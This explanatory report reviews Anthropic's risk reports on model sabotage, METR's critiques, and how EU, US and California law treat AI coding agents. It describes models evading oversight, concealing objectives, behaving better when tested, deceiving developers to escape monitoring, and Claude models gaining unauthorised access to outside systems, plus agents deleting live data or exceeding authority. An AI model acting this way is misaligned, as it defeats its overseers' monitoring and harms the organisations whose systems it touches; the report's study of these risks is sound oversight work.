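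The February edition also included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations as a possible cause. Two months later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) excluded "honest mistakes" and deliberate misuse by people. The August edition also excludes mistakes and sloppy code, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. The assessment therefore doesn't cover an agent that wipes a live database because it misunderstood its task, and the rating doesn't measure the chance that Claude will cause an outage.

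The series began with a pilot by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*.

| Published | Main models assessed | Anthropic's rating of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
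| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 | Low |

In April, Anthropic assessed separately how likely Mythos Preview was to attempt something harmful and how likely an attempt was to succeed. For the first, it cited tests of the model's behaviour, checks for training tasks that reward cheating, and its experience with earlier models. For the second, it cited monitoring of the model's activity, AI review of pull requests, and sandboxes. Anthropic also admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It did not think these errors made the model dangerous, but said the same rigour would not be enough for more capable models.

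The first of eight claims in the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to evade oversight on purpose. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic concedes that many of the other claims would fail if this one were false. Suppose a harmful change has to get past a safety test, a monitor and a reviewer, and their misses are independent. If each stops 90% of such changes, one in 1,000 gets through. If the model can hide what it is doing, so that each stops only 20%, about half get through.

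### Why the rating rose

Anthropic raised its risk rating to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026). Mowshowitz writes that the company's argument still supported a very low rating, but that Anthropic chose the higher one because it had become less certain.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed them on 30 July. In August it discovered that the search had missed some transcripts, and it found the fourth case among them. It then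 scanned 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

The fourth case dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. When Anthropic rated the risk from Opus 4.6 in February, it did not know that the model had already entered a real outside system, and it took about seven months to find out. This doesn't prove the rating wrong, because the model had been told that nothing was real. But Anthropic's argument relies partly on the absence of warning signs, and it had missed one. Mowshowitz similarly objects that Anthropic looked for the first three cases only after events at OpenAI prompted a review.

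### METR's reviews

METR has reviewed several of these assessments. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but thought several supporting claims were weak. It worried that the model might behave better when it recognised a test, and noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed. METR was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

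No such public record exists for Model 2. Anthropic's staff use it heavily to write software and generate training data, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), but the company does not plan to release it.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August edition for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

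If limited capability is the main reason for a low rating, the rating has to be argued again for each stronger model. The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, although it removed nothing.

Anthropic does not appear to have answered the October review in detail, but it has responded to a later one. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. It found that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and it attributed most of the speedup to AI doing research work.

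Anthropic treats a doubling in the pace of progress as an early warning, and in August it said it had not reached that threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low in July but found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

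Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Liam Byrne, who chairs a UK parliamentary committee, asked why. White (2026), head of Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, replied that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not release the evidence, even to the committee, because it could help other developers move faster. White accepted that withholding the evidence makes METR's work hard to verify.

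Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access for a pilot assessment of the agents they use internally, which led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

### What Anthropic's prospectus tells investors

Anthropic chose to publish its risk reports in this form, but it must publish a prospectus to sell shares to the public. The prospectus, called an S-1, became public on 26 October 2026. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages describe threats to the business, according to Nolan.

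Anthropic tells investors in the filing that Claude writes "a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly does the company's research, including its safety research. A misbehaving model could undermine that research or introduce vulnerabilities into Anthropic's systems or the training of future models. Anthropic also warns that its models have become better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure their alignment "may decline". It adds that the insurance industry might not have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

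These warnings are more specific than most. The Conference Board, a business research group, found that 72% of companies in the S&P 500 index disclosed a material AI risk in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. The most common concern was damage to reputation, at 38%, while 20% mentioned cybersecurity. The 72% figure covers every use of AI, from chatbots to hiring, so it doesn't show how many companies warned about AI-written code.

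Some companies have released facts about their dependence on AI without connecting them to a risk. Oracle did this in its annual filing, and executives at Google and Spotify did it in public statements. An investor would learn more from the share of changes that reach production without a second person reading them, the number of serious incidents traced to AI-assisted changes, and the number of engineers who could repair each critical system without AI. US securities rules do not specifically require companies to disclose any of these figures.

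### What a risk factor commits a firm to

In the United States, the SEC requires companies to describe the material factors that make their shares risky, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Companies don't have to estimate how likely the harm is or promise to prevent it. For example, the warnings that Nolan quotes don't commit Anthropic to reviewing Claude's code.

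Disclosing risk factors also protects the company, because investors who lose money will find it harder to argue that they weren't warned. A long list of risks may therefore reflect legal caution as much as the riskiness of the business.

But a company can be sued for describing something that has already happened as only a possibility. Facebook warned investors that outsiders might misuse its users' data when, shareholders alleged, it knew that one already had. A federal appeals court let the claim proceed in 2023, and the Supreme Court dismissed Facebook's appeal in 2024 without deciding it. A firm that knows an agent has created a serious security flaw in its systems would take a similar risk by writing only that agents "could" do so. The standard is stricter for a prospectus, because investors can sue over a material misstatement without proving that the company meant to mislead them.

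Listed companies must also report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The SEC has said that accidents can count, so the rule could apply if an AI agent wiped customers' data by mistake. The company first judges whether an incident is material, and the form has no question about whether AI was involved.

### Banks and insurers in the European Union

Financial firms in the EU face much more detailed rules. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA, unrelated to Google's research programme of the same name) has applied since January 2025. It covers banks, insurers, investment firms, payment companies and licensed crypto businesses, among others, and the smallest firms have lighter duties.

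The Act applies the same rules to code written by people and by AI. A bank must record, test, assess and approve every change to its systems, and the people who approve a change must be independent of those who request or make it. An agent's pull request would probably fail this requirement if the only person to approve it was the developer who gave the agent its task. When a bank uses its own systems to restore data from backups, those systems must be separate from the original ones. PocketOS would not have met either the approval or the backup requirement, but the Act did not cover it because it was a software company.

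A bank must notify its supervisor within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. It must then send a fuller report within three days and a final one about a month later. The bank's management body is ultimately responsible for technology risk and can't pass that responsibility to a supplier.

The Act also covers suppliers. A bank that rents a coding agent must list the contract in a register. If the agent supports a critical function, the bank also needs an exit plan and the right to inspect the supplier. Whether an agent supports a critical function isn't always obvious. If it only writes payment code, payments continue when it is unavailable, so the bank might argue that they don't depend on it. That argument is much weaker if the agent also repairs the payment system at night and the bank has dismissed the engineers who used to do it.

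European supervisors directly oversee the suppliers they consider critical to the financial sector. Their first list, from November 2025, has 19 companies. It includes the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not Anthropic or OpenAI. When a bank uses Claude through AWS, the supervisors therefore directly oversee the cloud provider but not Anthropic, which develops the model.

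The Act sets no minimum number of developers and no limit on how much code AI may write. A bank could follow the Act's approval rules exactly and still have nobody who understands the payment system. The bank's yearly tests of critical systems might reveal this, but only if it ran them with the AI agents turned off.

### Controls over financial reporting in the United States

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 applies to companies whose shares trade publicly in the United States, whatever their industry. Each year, management must assess whether the company's controls would prevent or catch a material error in its accounts. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls. The chief executive and chief financial officer personally certify the company's reports. A newly listed company can wait until its second annual report to provide its first assessment.

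These duties apply to AI-written code when the code helps produce the company's financial accounts. Suppose the online shop is publicly listed and an agent rewrites the program that records refunds. Auditors normally want evidence that somebody authorised, tested and approved the change, and that whoever wrote it could not release it alone. An agent that inherits an engineer's access, as Amazon's Kiro did, can break this separation even if nobody intended it to.

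The shop could have to disclose a "material weakness" in its controls even if every refund were correct. Such a weakness exists when there is a reasonable possibility that the controls would miss a material error, as when agents can change the refund program with no effective check. The shop would then have to report that its controls are ineffective, which can hurt its share price and raise its audit costs.

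The law does not cover failures that leave the accounts accurate. If an AI agent's change took the shop offline for a day, the lost sales would appear correctly as lower revenue, and the controls over financial reporting would have worked. The law also mostly doesn't apply to private companies, and it doesn't require human review. A company may rely on an automated check if it can show that the check works, which would be harder if the checker were a related AI model that misses the same errors as the model that wrote the code.

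### California's rules for AI developers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Firms that only use such a developer's models have no duties under the law.

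The law is unusual because it covers a developer's use of its own models as well as their release. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of that risk, normally every three months. If a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, the developer must report it within 15 days if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it.

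Under SB 53, a risk is "catastrophic" if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve certain conduct by the model, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Moonwell's loss of $1.78 million would be far too small to qualify. The highest penalty is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic earned in about eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, and the law doesn't require an outside audit.

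A developer's published risk report may not fulfil these duties. Anthropic handles SB 53's definitions and requirements in a separate compliance framework. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, has criticised that framework for containing no binding provisions on internal deployment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the framework by saying the company needs flexibility, and said Anthropic had argued for a stronger law than California passed. Calvin's criticism matters because a developer that must follow its own framework can limit its legal risk by promising little, though detailed promises could be out of date within months.

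### Guidance from US financial supervisors in 2026

Financial supervisors have begun to address AI agents, mostly without creating new duties. FINRA, which supervises US stockbrokers, warned in its 2026 oversight report that agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority a user meant to give them, and take so many steps that nobody can reconstruct what happened. It suggested that brokers consider monitoring what agents can access, recording their actions, restricting what they can do and deciding where a person must step in. The report does not make these steps mandatory, but a broker that took them would have a better chance of stopping a failure like Knight Capital's.

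In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators replaced their guidance on the risks of the models that banks use, for example to estimate loan losses. They excluded generative AI and AI agents from the new version because the technology is changing quickly. Banks must still operate safely and manage their suppliers, so their use of coding agents is still subject to supervision. But the new guidance does not specify how much testing an agent needs before it can change live systems.

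### Four failures under the three laws

The table shows how the laws would apply to four hypothetical failures, assuming the bank operates in the EU and is listed in the United States.

| Failure | EU resilience act | US rules on financial controls | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes a bank's live payment records | The bank must report it if it is major | Applies if the records feed the accounts | Does not apply |
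| An agent's code records a listed shop's refunds twice | Does not apply | Applies if the controls could miss a material error | Does not apply |
| A large AI developer's model deceives it to escape monitoring during internal work | Does not apply | Applies only if it affects controls over the accounts | The developer must report it if catastrophic risk materially increases |
| An agent deletes a small private company's bookings | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |

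The last case is close to what happened at PocketOS. None of the three laws would have required the company to limit its agent's access token, keep a separate backup or tell anyone what the agent had done. Other laws could still apply, for example if the deleted records included personal data, and the company's customers might have claims under their contracts.
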